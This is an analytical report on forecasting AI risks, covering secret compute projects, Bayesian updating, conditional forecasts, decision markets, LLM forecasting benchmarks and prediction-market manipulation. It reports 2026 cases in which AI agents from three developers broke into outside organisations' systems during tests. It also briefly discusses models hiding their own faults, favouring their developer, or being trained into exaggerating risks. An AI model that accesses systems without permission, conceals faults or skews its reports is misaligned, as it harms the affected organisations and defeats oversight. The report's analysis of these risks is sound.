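Silence in publishing used to be a strong clue to secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin about it. Silence means much less in AI today, because it is normal for a company to publish nothing about its next model. OpenAI published how it trained GPT-3 in 2020, and Google published detailed research on scaling in 2022, but Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes such openness as a norm that companies would now have to re-establish.

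Published estimates of the overall chance of detection differ. Koopmanschap and Barten think that facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody hides them. If somebody does, they can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic in its scenario of a US–China agreement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), it estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Koopmanschap and Barten leave a million chips unaccounted for, about 5 per cent of the total. Much of the difference may be because the scenario gives governments access to manufacturers' customer records.

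A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes competent American enforcement and a Chinese effort that begins a year before the deal. The AI Futures Project says its staff had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that even a project spread over many small sites would be "highly unlikely" to stay secret, but it assumes that the international agreement MIRI is campaigning for is in place.

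### How far one sign should move a forecast

Suppose an office thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a certain state is running a secret project. Satellite analysts then find an unexplained building with large cooling towers. They would expect to find one 30 per cent of the time if the project exists and 3 per cent of the time if it doesn't (these numbers are invented), so the sign is ten times likelier if the project exists. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by ten:

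2 to 98 becomes 20 to 98, or about 17 per cent

If the state is hiding its cooling equipment, the analysts might find the sign only 9 per cent of the time. The ratio is then three:

2 to 98 becomes 6 to 98, or about 6 per cent

The same building therefore justifies very different forecasts depending on how good the state is at concealment, which the office doesn't know. If the office thinks the two cases are equally likely, the average ratio is 6.5 and the forecast is about 12 per cent. The state could also make the building weaker evidence by putting up harmless ones that look the same.

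With good concealment, not finding the sign would lower the forecast only from 2 to 1.9 per cent. Finding two independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of three, would raise it from 2 to about 16 per cent. But a competent security service would probably hide the power use, the purchases and the staff together, so these signs would not be independent, and an analyst who multiplied their ratios would be overconfident when several appeared.

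### AI agents in other people's systems

In 2026, AI agents from three developers got into outside organisations' computer systems without permission. All four cases below happened during the developers' own tests.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | by 12 August | government: 10 September; public: 24 September | agent read non-public files; OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records |
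| Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face | agents broke into the company's systems |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | from April | by 30 July | 30 July | models gained access to all three |
| Three companies (Google) | May | by late September | by late September | Gemini gained access to all three |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report and press coverage of it, and the Anthropic dates from Anadolu Agency. The month for Google comes from *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report from bzh.life. Anthropic's breaches began a month before Google's, although the report calls Google's case the first known of its kind. The "by" dates are the latest possible, since a developer may have known sooner.

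The Medicare case has the fullest record because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and texts in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from them. The government had first dated the breach to 18 June, which was the date in the US at the time. OpenAI had a record of the incident 54 days after it happened, and took another 29 days to tell Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it was "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI's email went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

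A forecast could hardly have prevented the June breach, because Anthropic's breaches from April, an obvious base rate, didn't become public until 30 July. By then the Hugging Face attack was public too, and a forecaster could usefully have estimated the chance that an AI agent had already broken into an Australian government system without anyone noticing. If the government runs 300 public websites and each has a 1 per cent chance of having been breached (both numbers are invented), the chance that at least one has been breached is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), assuming the risks are independent. Such a forecast would have justified searching the logs of all 300 sites in early August, about six weeks before OpenAI's email, though it couldn't have pointed to the Medicare portal.

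The search might still have found nothing. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia is investigating why government systems failed to detect the breach. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Hugging Face did notice its own breach, but only OpenAI's records could show whose agents were responsible.

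A reporting duty would have shortened only part of the Medicare delay. If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner. Shortening the 54 days before that would have required OpenAI, or an outside inspector with access to its logs, to check the agents' actions faster. Australia is considering mandatory reports of AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome them. But organisations don't always meet such duties promptly. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, an audit found that the agency that runs Medicare reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, 117 of these at least 50 days after discovering them.

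These delays are probably shorter than those for deliberate misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic had logs of their tests, and both eventually chose to disclose what they found. A criminal using an open-weight model leaves the developer no log and won't report anything. Loss figures can help forecasters estimate how common such attacks will be, but learning about a particular one beforehand requires an informant or access to the criminals' messages. Early warning of a plot inside an AI company might likewise come only from an employee whom the law protects.

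An agency should be wary of relying on a developer's own model to forecast risks from that developer. The developer could train the model to give reassuring answers about the company, and a misaligned model might hide its own faults. A more ordinary problem is that much of the public evidence about a company comes from the company. OpenAI already uses its own models to review about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour by its agents. Using models makes sense at that scale, but models that share the agents' faults could miss the same incidents every time. An agency could put each question to forecasters built on rival companies' models and to an open-weight model that it runs itself. It could also swap the companies' names in otherwise identical questions. If the forecast risk fell whenever a question named the model's own developer, the agency would know not to trust that model's low forecasts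 for the developer.

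## Conditional forecasts and decision markets for choosing a response

An official who hears that AI-assisted attacks are likely also has to choose a response. She could ask for two conditional forecasts, which are probabilities of one event assuming that another happens. One would give the chance of serious harm if the government restricts the AI model that the attackers use, and the other would give the chance if it doesn't. She could compare the two to choose a policy, but the comparison can favour the wrong one.

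### Why a useful restriction can look harmful

Governments are more likely to restrict a model when they have seen signs of danger, so a restriction is itself a bad sign. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. Officials see much of the evidence, and they restrict the model with probability 0.9 if it is dangerous and 0.1 if it isn't. A dangerous model leads to serious harm 30 per cent of the time, or 15 per cent of the time under a restriction. With a safe model the figure is 1 per cent either way. (All these numbers are invented.)

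Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. Governments restrict 180 of the dangerous ones and 80 of the safe ones, and harm follows in about 28 of these 260 cases, or 10.7 per cent. They do not restrict the other 740 models, of which only 20 are dangerous, and harm follows in about 13 of these cases, or 1.8 per cent. But harm would follow in 38 cases if governments restricted all 1,000 models, and in 68 if they restricted none.

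| Chance of serious harm | With restriction | Without restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast given what governments choose to do | 10.7% | 1.8% |
| If governments treated every model the same way | 3.8% | 6.8% |

The restriction nearly halves the harm, yet the conditional forecasts make it look six times as dangerous as doing nothing. With H for harm, R for the restriction and D for whether the model is dangerous, the conditional forecast is

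P(H | R) = Σ P(H | R, D) × P(D | R)

and the chance of harm if someone imposes the restriction regardless of the evidence is

P(H | do(R)) = Σ P(H | R, D) × P(D)

Both formulas add up the same two cases, dangerous and safe models. The conditional forecast weights them by the share of restricted models that are dangerous (69 per cent here), while the causal one uses the share of all models that are dangerous (20 per cent).

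The error arises because officials know something that the forecaster doesn't. If officials decided without any evidence, the conditional forecasts would also be 3.8 and 6.8 per cent. With AI, the best evidence is often secret, so the error could be large. When the US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, an outside forecaster could reasonably have raised their estimate of the danger because the government might have known something they didn't.

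### Decision markets

Overcoming Bias' *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* recalls that in 1999 its author, the economist Robin Hanson, described how markets could advise on decisions, an idea he later called "futarchy" when applied to government. An agency considering a restriction would open two markets. In one, a contract pays $1 if serious harm happens by the end of 2028, but counts only if the agency imposes the restriction. In the other, the same contract counts only if it doesn't. The agency picks the action with the lower price for harm, then cancels the other market and refunds its traders. Because of the refund, traders care only about what happens if their market's condition comes true, so each price is a conditional forecast.

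If traders expected officials to behave as in the example, the prices would be about 11 cents and 2 cents, and the agency would choose to do nothing. Critics have raised this objection since at least 2015, when *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gave an example of a society that runs on futarchy and makes the wrong choice. Dynomight made the same point in 2022 in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. A later essay, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, uses vitamin D as an analogy. People with high levels of the vitamin die less often, but they are also richer and thinner, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little.

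Hanson accepts that the problem exists and calls it "decision selection bias". It arises only when new information comes out after prices form and then influences the decision. In Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias*, he suggests making the moment of decision clear, reading prices over a short, known period, and paying more for information just before it. Letting officials trade could also bring what they know into the price.

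Proponents' more radical reply is to let the market make the decision, so that officials' private evidence no longer affects it. According to *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, they could reply this way because the critics' examples relied on an outside event influencing the decision. But the market's own decision can also be a sign of outside conditions. Suppose a proposal passes whenever traders bid its price up, and they do so mainly when they have heard good news about the economy. The proposal will then pass mostly in good times, and its price will reflect those good times as well as the proposal's own effect.

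Traders who understand all this may still have a reason to mislead the agency. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager choosing between two developers. The market puts developer A's chance of finishing a project on time at 60 per cent and B's at 80. An expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70 per cent. If she only corrects A's price, the manager still hires B, A's market is void and she earns nothing. She does better by also pushing B's price below 70, so that the manager hires A and she is paid for her correction. Othman and Sandholm had already proved that no scoring rule can reward every trader for honesty, even on a single trade, if the decision-maker always picks the action that looks best.

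### Leaving a little to chance

A small chance of acting at random can fix both problems. To remove the selection bias, the agency could announce that a coin flip will decide one case in a hundred, and that contracts will count only in those cases. The coin flip doesn't depend on the evidence, so the chance that the model is dangerous is 20 per cent whether the coin lands on "restrict" or "don't restrict". The prices should then be close to 3.8 and 6.8 cents, and the agency can use them to decide the other 99 cases. The limit on which contracts count is essential, because if they counted in every case, the coin would lower the first price only from 10.7 to 10.6 cents.

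Traders would get their money back 99 times in 100, which gives them little reason to do research. The agency could offset this by letting them use the same money in a hundred markets at once, since only about one would count.

Randomness also removes the incentive to mislead. Chen and colleagues divide each trader's reward by the probability of the action that the decision-maker takes:

reward = ordinary score / probability of the action taken

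Suppose correcting A's price is worth $100 and the manager now has a 5 per cent chance of hiring A. The expert earns $2,000 if he hires A and nothing from this correction otherwise, so she expects $100. If she tricked him into raising that chance to 95 per cent, her payment for a hire would fall to about $105 and she would still expect $100, so she no longer gains by influencing the choice.

Chen and colleagues proved that such a market needs every action to have some chance of happening, and that the smaller the chance, the more the organiser could lose. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the $100 correction could cost $100,000. Their guarantee covers only a single trade, so an expert who trades repeatedly could still mislead others first and profit from their mistakes later. It also leaves out traders with an outside stake in the decision. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang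 and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to run a market of this kind through ordinary buying and selling, with the same expected payoffs.

The obvious objection is that no government will decide whether to restrict a dangerous AI model by tossing a coin. Hanson's less disruptive version is to reject at random about 5 per cent of the changes that the system would otherwise adopt. In the example, the chance of harm is 21.1 per cent after a random rejection and 10.7 per cent when the restriction goes ahead. This comparison correctly shows that the restriction roughly halves the chance of harm in the cases where governments would use it. But the agency would have to forecast random rejections separately, because combining them with ordinary refusals would give a figure of 2.1 per cent, which is as misleading as before.

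Across all the cases where governments want a restriction, random rejection would raise the chance of harm from 10.7 to about 11.2 per cent. That increase may be tolerable for fraud, but hardly for a disaster that could kill millions.

Smaller measures are easier to randomise than a worldwide restriction on a model, which leaves no unrestricted group for comparison. If engineers can visit only 150 of 300 water utilities in the first month, drawing lots is an easy way to choose which go first. Comparing the two groups a month later would show how much the visits helped.

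### Asking an AI forecaster for the effect

An agency could also ask a language-model forecaster for conditional forecasts and combine them, rather than asking the causal question directly. It would ask for the chance of harm with and without the restriction, first assuming the model is dangerous and then assuming it is safe, and weight the answers by the probability of each case, as in the second formula above. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute described this approach to Astral Codex Ten. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but manageable for a machine. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

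The method depends on choosing the right factors to hold fixed. If officials respond to a secret intelligence report and the agency leaves the report out of the factors, the error returns. It is also a mistake to include a factor that the restriction is supposed to change, such as whether criminals can still get the model. Holding that factor fixed would make the restriction seem to do nothing.

The evidence on how well AI systems handle such questions is fairly discouraging. Models did much worse on the institute's conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and apparently didn't fully understand what a conditional question was. In 2026 its researchers wouldn't guess whether current systems were better or worse at these questions than an average smart person, and they were preparing a benchmark to find out. Tests on real events have a basic limitation, though, because they can't show what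 would have happened under other conditions.

Games don't have this problem. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) use Freeciv, the strategy game from the earlier study of growth forecasts. They copy a saved game, change one thing, play on from the altered copy and score the forecasts against what happens there. In two pilots, they switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models forecast more accurately when told about the change, though the gains were small (0.013 to 0.062).

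A tenth model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a Brier score of about 0.17 when the added condition was empty, but 0.36 when the condition was the real change of government, which is worse than answering 50 per cent to everything. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was responding to the change itself and not just to the word "if", but its response was badly wrong. They describe the pilots as demonstrations.

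Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a much larger test in the same game, with 475 worlds and eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They made eleven kinds of change, such as adding to a treasury or altering one civilisation's attitude to another. For comparison, they also played on from an unchanged copy and from a copy with a placebo change that should make almost no difference.

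Ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance, but all were poor at predicting the size. The size score compares the error with the true effect:

score = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects / total size of the true effects)

A forecaster who always predicts no effect scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If a restriction lowers harm by 3 points and a forecaster predicts 9, the error is 6 and the score is −1. Every model scored below 0 in the main test, from −0.08 for Claude Opus 5 to −0.65. They mostly overreacted, and many shifted their forecasts about as much for a placebo as for a real change.

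Models that were better at ordinary forecasting were not reliably better at predicting the effects of a change or at giving advice. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, was the best at predicting what would happen without a change, but it scored only half as well as Claude Opus 5 at predicting the direction of a change's effects. The researchers also had models advise a weaker AI player. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised the player's score slightly, while advice from Kimi K3, which had the best ordinary forecasts of the four advisers, seemed to lower it.

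When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, its size score rose from −0.60 to 0.13, and it reacted far less to placebos. Nobody has such a manual for AI policy, and criminals adapt, whereas the game's civilisations follow fixed rules. An agency should probably trust these systems more on whether a measure would help than on how much. It could also run its own placebo test by asking what would happen if the ministry renamed its AI office. If the renaming moved the forecast as much as a restriction did, the agency would know to ignore the size of both effects.

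### What LEAP's comparison shows

The largest set of conditional forecasts about AI risk comes from Wave 9 of the LEAP panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists forecast several kinds of harm under two scenarios for 2030: a slow one, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years.

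| Median expert forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophe risk this century | about 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

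The panel also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia are the only two now, and without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected little change. If AI progressed rapidly, the median expert gave about a 25 per cent chance that the total would reach four or more, and a 5 per cent chance that it would reach five. The institute's summary gives no figure for slow progress, so these numbers don't show how much the forecast depends on the speed of AI progress.

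Experts associate faster progress with much more danger, and their written reasons suggest that they think it is partly a cause. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. Panellists also don't seem to have treated rapid progress as a sign of a more dangerous world in general, because their estimates imply about 5 percentage points of risk from other catastrophes in both scenarios. With rapid progress, the risk from AI is 10 per cent, which is 67 per cent of the total. With slower progress, it is 2 per cent, which is 30 per cent of the total. This is only a rough check because it divides medians.

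The gaps between the cybercrime forecasts are harder to attribute to faster AI progress. Progress between 2027 and 2030 can't change what criminals steal in 2026, yet the forecasts for 2026 differ by $6 billion. Faster progress in the second half of 2026 might explain some of that. The rest probably comes from inference, because someone who learns that AI will advance rapidly by 2030 may conclude it is already doing more harm than they had thought. The same reasoning may account for part of the $24 billion gap in 2031. The institute claims only to "partially identify" the added risk.

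The comparison also doesn't show which policy a government should choose. Progress could slow because of a treaty, a technical obstacle or a war that cuts off the supply of chips, and the risk of catastrophe is unlikely to be the same in each case. The 2 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a treaty would achieve. The medians also hide disagreement between experts, which accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts in the panel's earlier waves, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

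A more useful survey would hold rapid progress fixed and vary the policy, for example by asking about catastrophe with and without compulsory inspections of AI companies. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, made an early attempt at this in a two-day workshop in 2023. Participants forecast the chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront in 2030, with and without policies on AI hardware. Their answers were 51 and 68 per cent, and the lower figure is presumably the one with the policies. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience". The number of developers also does not show whether the policies would make anyone safer.

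### Warnings that undo themselves

Some LEAP panellists doubted that a catastrophe would reach the 10 per cent threshold because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first. Their low forecasts therefore depend partly on governments responding, and an official who took them as a reason not to pass those laws would remove part of the basis for the forecasts.

A warning can also become inaccurate because people act on it. Suppose the chance of a successful attack on a water utility is 30 per cent if it leaves its software unpatched and 5 per cent if it patches, and that utilities patch whenever they hear a forecast of 20 per cent or more. Any forecast of at least 20 per cent then lowers the true chance to 5 per cent, while any lower forecast leaves it at 30, so no forecast can be accurate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative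 Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls this the prophet's dilemma and gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads to social distancing, which then keeps cases low.

If utilities reacted more gradually, a forecast could be correct. For example, if 40 per cent of them patched on hearing "20 per cent", the average risk would be exactly 20 per cent (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5). But that figure mixes the danger with a guess about how utilities will react, and it would hide the 30 per cent risk that an unprepared utility needs to know about. Some Covid-19 forecasters avoided the problem by looking only a short way ahead, before new measures could have much effect. This makes forecasts accurate, but they are useless as warnings if they come too late for anyone to act.

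The better solution is to give both conditional forecasts, 30 per cent without patching and 5 per cent with it. Both stay correct whatever the utilities do, as long as the forecast affects the attack only through the patching. If publishing the forecast also made the hackers hurry, the numbers would be wrong again. The Forecasting Research Institute uses conditional forecasts differently, building conditional trees to find events that would be informative, whether or not anyone can control them.

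Scoring is still a problem, because once people act on a warning, nobody can observe what would have happened if they hadn't. A forecaster could exploit this by exaggerating the risk. Suppose she believes the risk without patching is 15 per cent, which is below the level at which utilities act. If she says so, they don't patch, and her expected Brier score is 0.1275. If she says 25 per cent, they patch, and only her forecast of 5 per cent with patching can be scored, for an expected score of 0.0475. The false alarm would more than halve her expected error. A company that kept retraining an AI forecaster on the results of its own published warnings might unintentionally train it to exaggerate risks in the same way.

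Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, even with conditional forecasts. One of their remedies is to reward the forecaster mainly for the outcome the decision-maker wants, with a smaller reward for accuracy. An agency would then pay her more when there are fewer successful attacks, after subtracting the cost of patching, so a needless alarm would reduce her pay. But the outcome depends on much besides the forecast, so most of her pay in any one year would depend on luck. Where possible, it is simpler to choose by lottery which utilities get help first. Some utilities then go unpatched for a month whatever the forecaster says, so the agency can score both of her conditional forecasts.

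## Manipulation of prediction markets by interested parties

Decision markets rely on traders who want to profit from accurate prices, but some people would gain more from inaccurate ones. An AI developer might want a low price on a contract about its model causing harm, because a high price could bring inspectors. Someone planning to cause harm might want a high price on a different danger, to draw attention away from the plan. In 2003 the US government cancelled a planned market on events in the Middle East. The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued that traders could have manipulated it to create "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm".

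### What it costs to move a price

Many questions about AI risk would attract few traders, so a buyer might wait days for a seller. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed market scoring rules to solve this problem. Software always offers to trade, and it changes the price after each trade. Under the logarithmic version, raising the price of a contract that pays $1 if an event happens from p to q costs

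cost = b × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The sponsor chooses b, which sets the market's depth. The larger b is, the more money it takes to move the price. To lower the price from p to q, a trader buys contracts that pay $1 if the event doesn't happen, at a total cost of b × ln(p/q).

The rule amounts to a series of logarithmic scores, as *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains. Each trader earns the score of the new price minus the score of the old one:

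profit = b × ln(new price of the actual outcome / old price of the actual outcome)

A trader who thinks the risk is 5 per cent does best on average by moving the price to 5 cents, provided she is risk-neutral and doesn't plan to trade again.

Suppose b is $10,000 for a contract on a successful AI-assisted attack on a water utility this year. The price is 5 cents, which matches the true risk of 5 per cent.

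| Trade | No attack | Attack | Average at a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator lowers the price from 5 to 2 cents | gains $311 | loses $9,163 | loses $163 |
| Manipulator raises the price from 5 to 50 cents | loses $6,419 | gains $23,026 | loses $4,946 |
| Another trader returns the price from 2 to 5 cents | loses $311 | gains $9,163 | gains $163 |

Pushing down a prediction market's estimate of a small risk is cheap because the manipulator is betting against something unlikely. The manipulator ties up about $9,200 and usually gets it back with a small profit. Creating a false alarm costs about 30 times as much on average. This difference is a problem for a warning office if a missed disaster would do more damage than a false alarm.

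Other traders can correct the price, but on average they gain only what the manipulator loses, which is $163 here. To earn that, a trader would have to work out that the risk is 5 per cent rather than 2, and accept a 95 per cent chance of losing $311. She also can't be sure that a manipulator lowered the price, since it might have fallen because another trader had learned that the utilities had patched their software.

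If someone corrects the price, the manipulator can push it down again. Doing this every day for 30 days would cost about $4,900 on average, but the manipulator would have to put up about $275,000. A developer that didn't expect an attack would probably get that money back, while a plotter who knew the attack was coming would lose all of it. Quick correction is therefore a much better defence against the plotter than against the developer.

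A deeper market is harder to distort but costs the sponsor more. For the push from 5 to 2 cents to cost $100,000 on average, b would have to be about $6.1 million. The sponsor's largest possible loss, b × ln 2 for a market that opens at 50 cents, would then rise from about $6,900 to $4.3 million. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) describes losses of this kind as a subsidy to the traders who correct outdated prices. According to *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025), modern platforms prefer other mechanisms, partly because b is hard to choose for many different markets. But a market with little money behind it is cheap to move under any mechanism.

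### Whether the effects last

In 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter reported an early laboratory test of price manipulation. They paid some traders a bonus for high prices, but prices were still accurate because the other traders changed the prices at which they were willing to trade.

*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that manipulators could even make a market more accurate. In its model, other traders don't know what price the manipulator wants. Anyone who knows more than he does can profit from his trades, which gives traders a reason to study the question. The argument holds only if the profits are large enough to pay for that research, and $163 rarely would be. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) found in another laboratory experiment that well-funded manipulators could mislead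 people who relied on the prices.

In large election markets, prices have usually recovered quickly from attempted manipulation. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) describes how a single trader on the betting site TradeSports drove the price of a contract on President Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 within minutes on 15 October 2004. Five minutes after the attack began, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. After a slower attack that September, the recovery took about 45 minutes.

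The October attack may still have served its purpose. It cost about $20,000 and got coverage in the Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. A false alarm about an AI system could likewise make the news after the price had recovered. A brief attack could also mislead an office that reads the price at a known time. Hanson suggested reading prices over a short, known period to reduce selection bias in decision markets, but a manipulator would then know exactly when to trade. Averaging the price over several weeks would be safer but would delay a real alarm.

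Rhode and Strumpf also collected odds from the New York election betting markets of 1880 to 1944, where party officials bet openly. Newspapers alleged 46 attempts to mislead the market, 19 through outright manipulation and the rest through sham bets or bluffs. After alleged attempts to push up the prices of Democratic presidential candidates, those prices rose by about 12 points and then fell back sharply on the second day. Distortions seemed to last longer when the sample included state and city races. These cases are only allegations, and real news may have moved some of the prices.

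One of the researchers therefore made the trades himself. During the 2000 election he placed 11 randomly chosen bets, totalling $3,116, on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa. The bets moved prices by about 4 per cent on average. Half the effect disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve.

A richer manipulator can hold a price for longer. In *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) examined every Intrade trade on the 2012 US presidential election. One trader lost almost $6.9 million betting on Mitt Romney. On election night he spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes, which kept Barack Obama's price at about 70 while it rose on the rival exchange Betfair. Nobody could send new money to Intrade quickly enough to push the price past his orders. When he stopped at about 9 pm, Obama's price jumped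 to Betfair's level.

Rothschild and Sethi think the trader who backed Romney was probably trying to help the campaign's fundraising, morale or turnout, but they can't rule out that he simply believed Romney would win. The distortion was visible because Obama's price had been 5 to 10 points lower on Intrade than on Betfair for months, and a warning office could compare markets in the same way.

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) provides the best evidence on small markets. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets on the platform Manifold to three groups, raising the price by 5 percentage points in one, lowering it by 5 in another and leaving the third alone. Each price change cost at most 200 units of Manifold's play money, worth $2 in donations to charity.

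The pushes opened a 10-point gap between the raised and lowered prices, which narrowed to about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. In a follow-up with 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, the average push of 4 points cost $15.72. Other traders again corrected part of the change, but the raised prices stayed above the lowered ones for the rest of the roughly week-long experiment.

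Markets with more traders recovered faster. In the first week, other traders undid 33 per cent of the price change in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17 per cent in the others. They undid 47 per cent where Metaculus had the same question and 23 per cent where it did not, although that difference could be due to chance. People who can see an independent forecast have less reason to rely on the market's price. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their small pushes may have lasted because the new prices still looked plausible. A fall from 5 to 2 cents would look plausible too. However, their limit on costs excluded many markets with prices near 0 or 100, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about rare dangers.

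The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Large deliberate price shifts in busy markets tend to disappear within hours or days unless someone keeps paying to maintain them, while small ones in quiet markets can last for months. The average market in the Manifold sample had 27 traders, and many of the questions were about AI. Most markets on AI risk would probably resemble these more than presidential election markets.

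Manipulators can also be hard to distinguish from well-informed traders. In autumn 2024 a French trader bet more than $30 million on Donald Trump through several Polymarket accounts, and commentators suspected that he was trying to influence the election. Trump won, and the trader told the Wall Street Journal that he had relied on polls he had commissioned himself. The case shows why an office shouldn't dismiss a price just because one person moved it, although Trump's win doesn't prove that the trader was honest.

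*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) describes an experiment in which managers made too little use of prices when manipulators were in the market. Suspecting manipulation also led them to worse decisions when there was none. A manipulator might therefore not need to fool anyone, since crude attempts to move the price could be enough to make officials ignore it.

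### Bets as leaks

People with secret information can make a market more accurate by trading on it. Overton and Pan (2026), in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, report a spike in bets on the war about an hour before the US strikes began. According to CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026), an outside firm identified a group of suspected insider accounts that won 98 per cent of their bets. By May, users had bet more than $1 billion that year on military decisions and outcomes.

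An hour's lead time is too short for a utility that needs ten days to patch its software, though it might be enough to switch to manual control. The win rate also overstates how reliable the signal is, since the firm presumably noticed these accounts partly because they kept winning. An analyst watching live would also have seen spikes that no event followed.

In the water-utility market, an insider who knew the attack was coming could push the price from 5 to 50 cents and make about $23,000, mostly at the expense of traders who had earlier bet the price down to 5 cents. That profit might tempt a member of a criminal gang, but would hardly tempt an AI company employee who had learned of a plot and held shares worth millions. If only three people knew the secret, a sudden bet could also expose whoever placed it.

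Paying for leaks through a public market has serious drawbacks. Iran could see the Polymarket price too, and insiders who profit from surprises have a reason to keep quiet until they have placed their bets. An official might delay or recommend an action because of a bet. A private reward for whistleblowers would avoid the public signal and could pay for evidence instead of a hint, but it would work only if the person receiving the tip wasn't part of the plot.

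### Pressure on the people who settle bets

Traders can still profit after an event by changing the record of what happened. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh. Polymarket had a market on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, with more than $14 million in bets. Its rules didn't count intercepted missiles as strikes, as Common Dreams' *'Bone-Chilling': Gamblers ‘Vowing to Kill’ Journalist Unless He Changes Iran War Report* (2026) explains. People who had bet on "no" therefore wanted Fabian to write that only a fragment of an interceptor had landed.

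Polymarket users began by politely asking Fabian, an Israeli journalist, to correct his report. One person produced a forged email in which Fabian appeared to agree. Another threatened to kill him, saying Fabian was about to make them lose $900,000. A man who had bet on "no" offered one of Fabian's colleagues a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian to change the report, according to Protos' *Polymarket users try manipulate Israeli journalist with death threats, report*. Fabian refused and went to the police.

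Polymarket lets holders of a digital token called UMA settle disputed outcomes. This avoids relying on a single reporter, but a token holder may have bet on the outcome.

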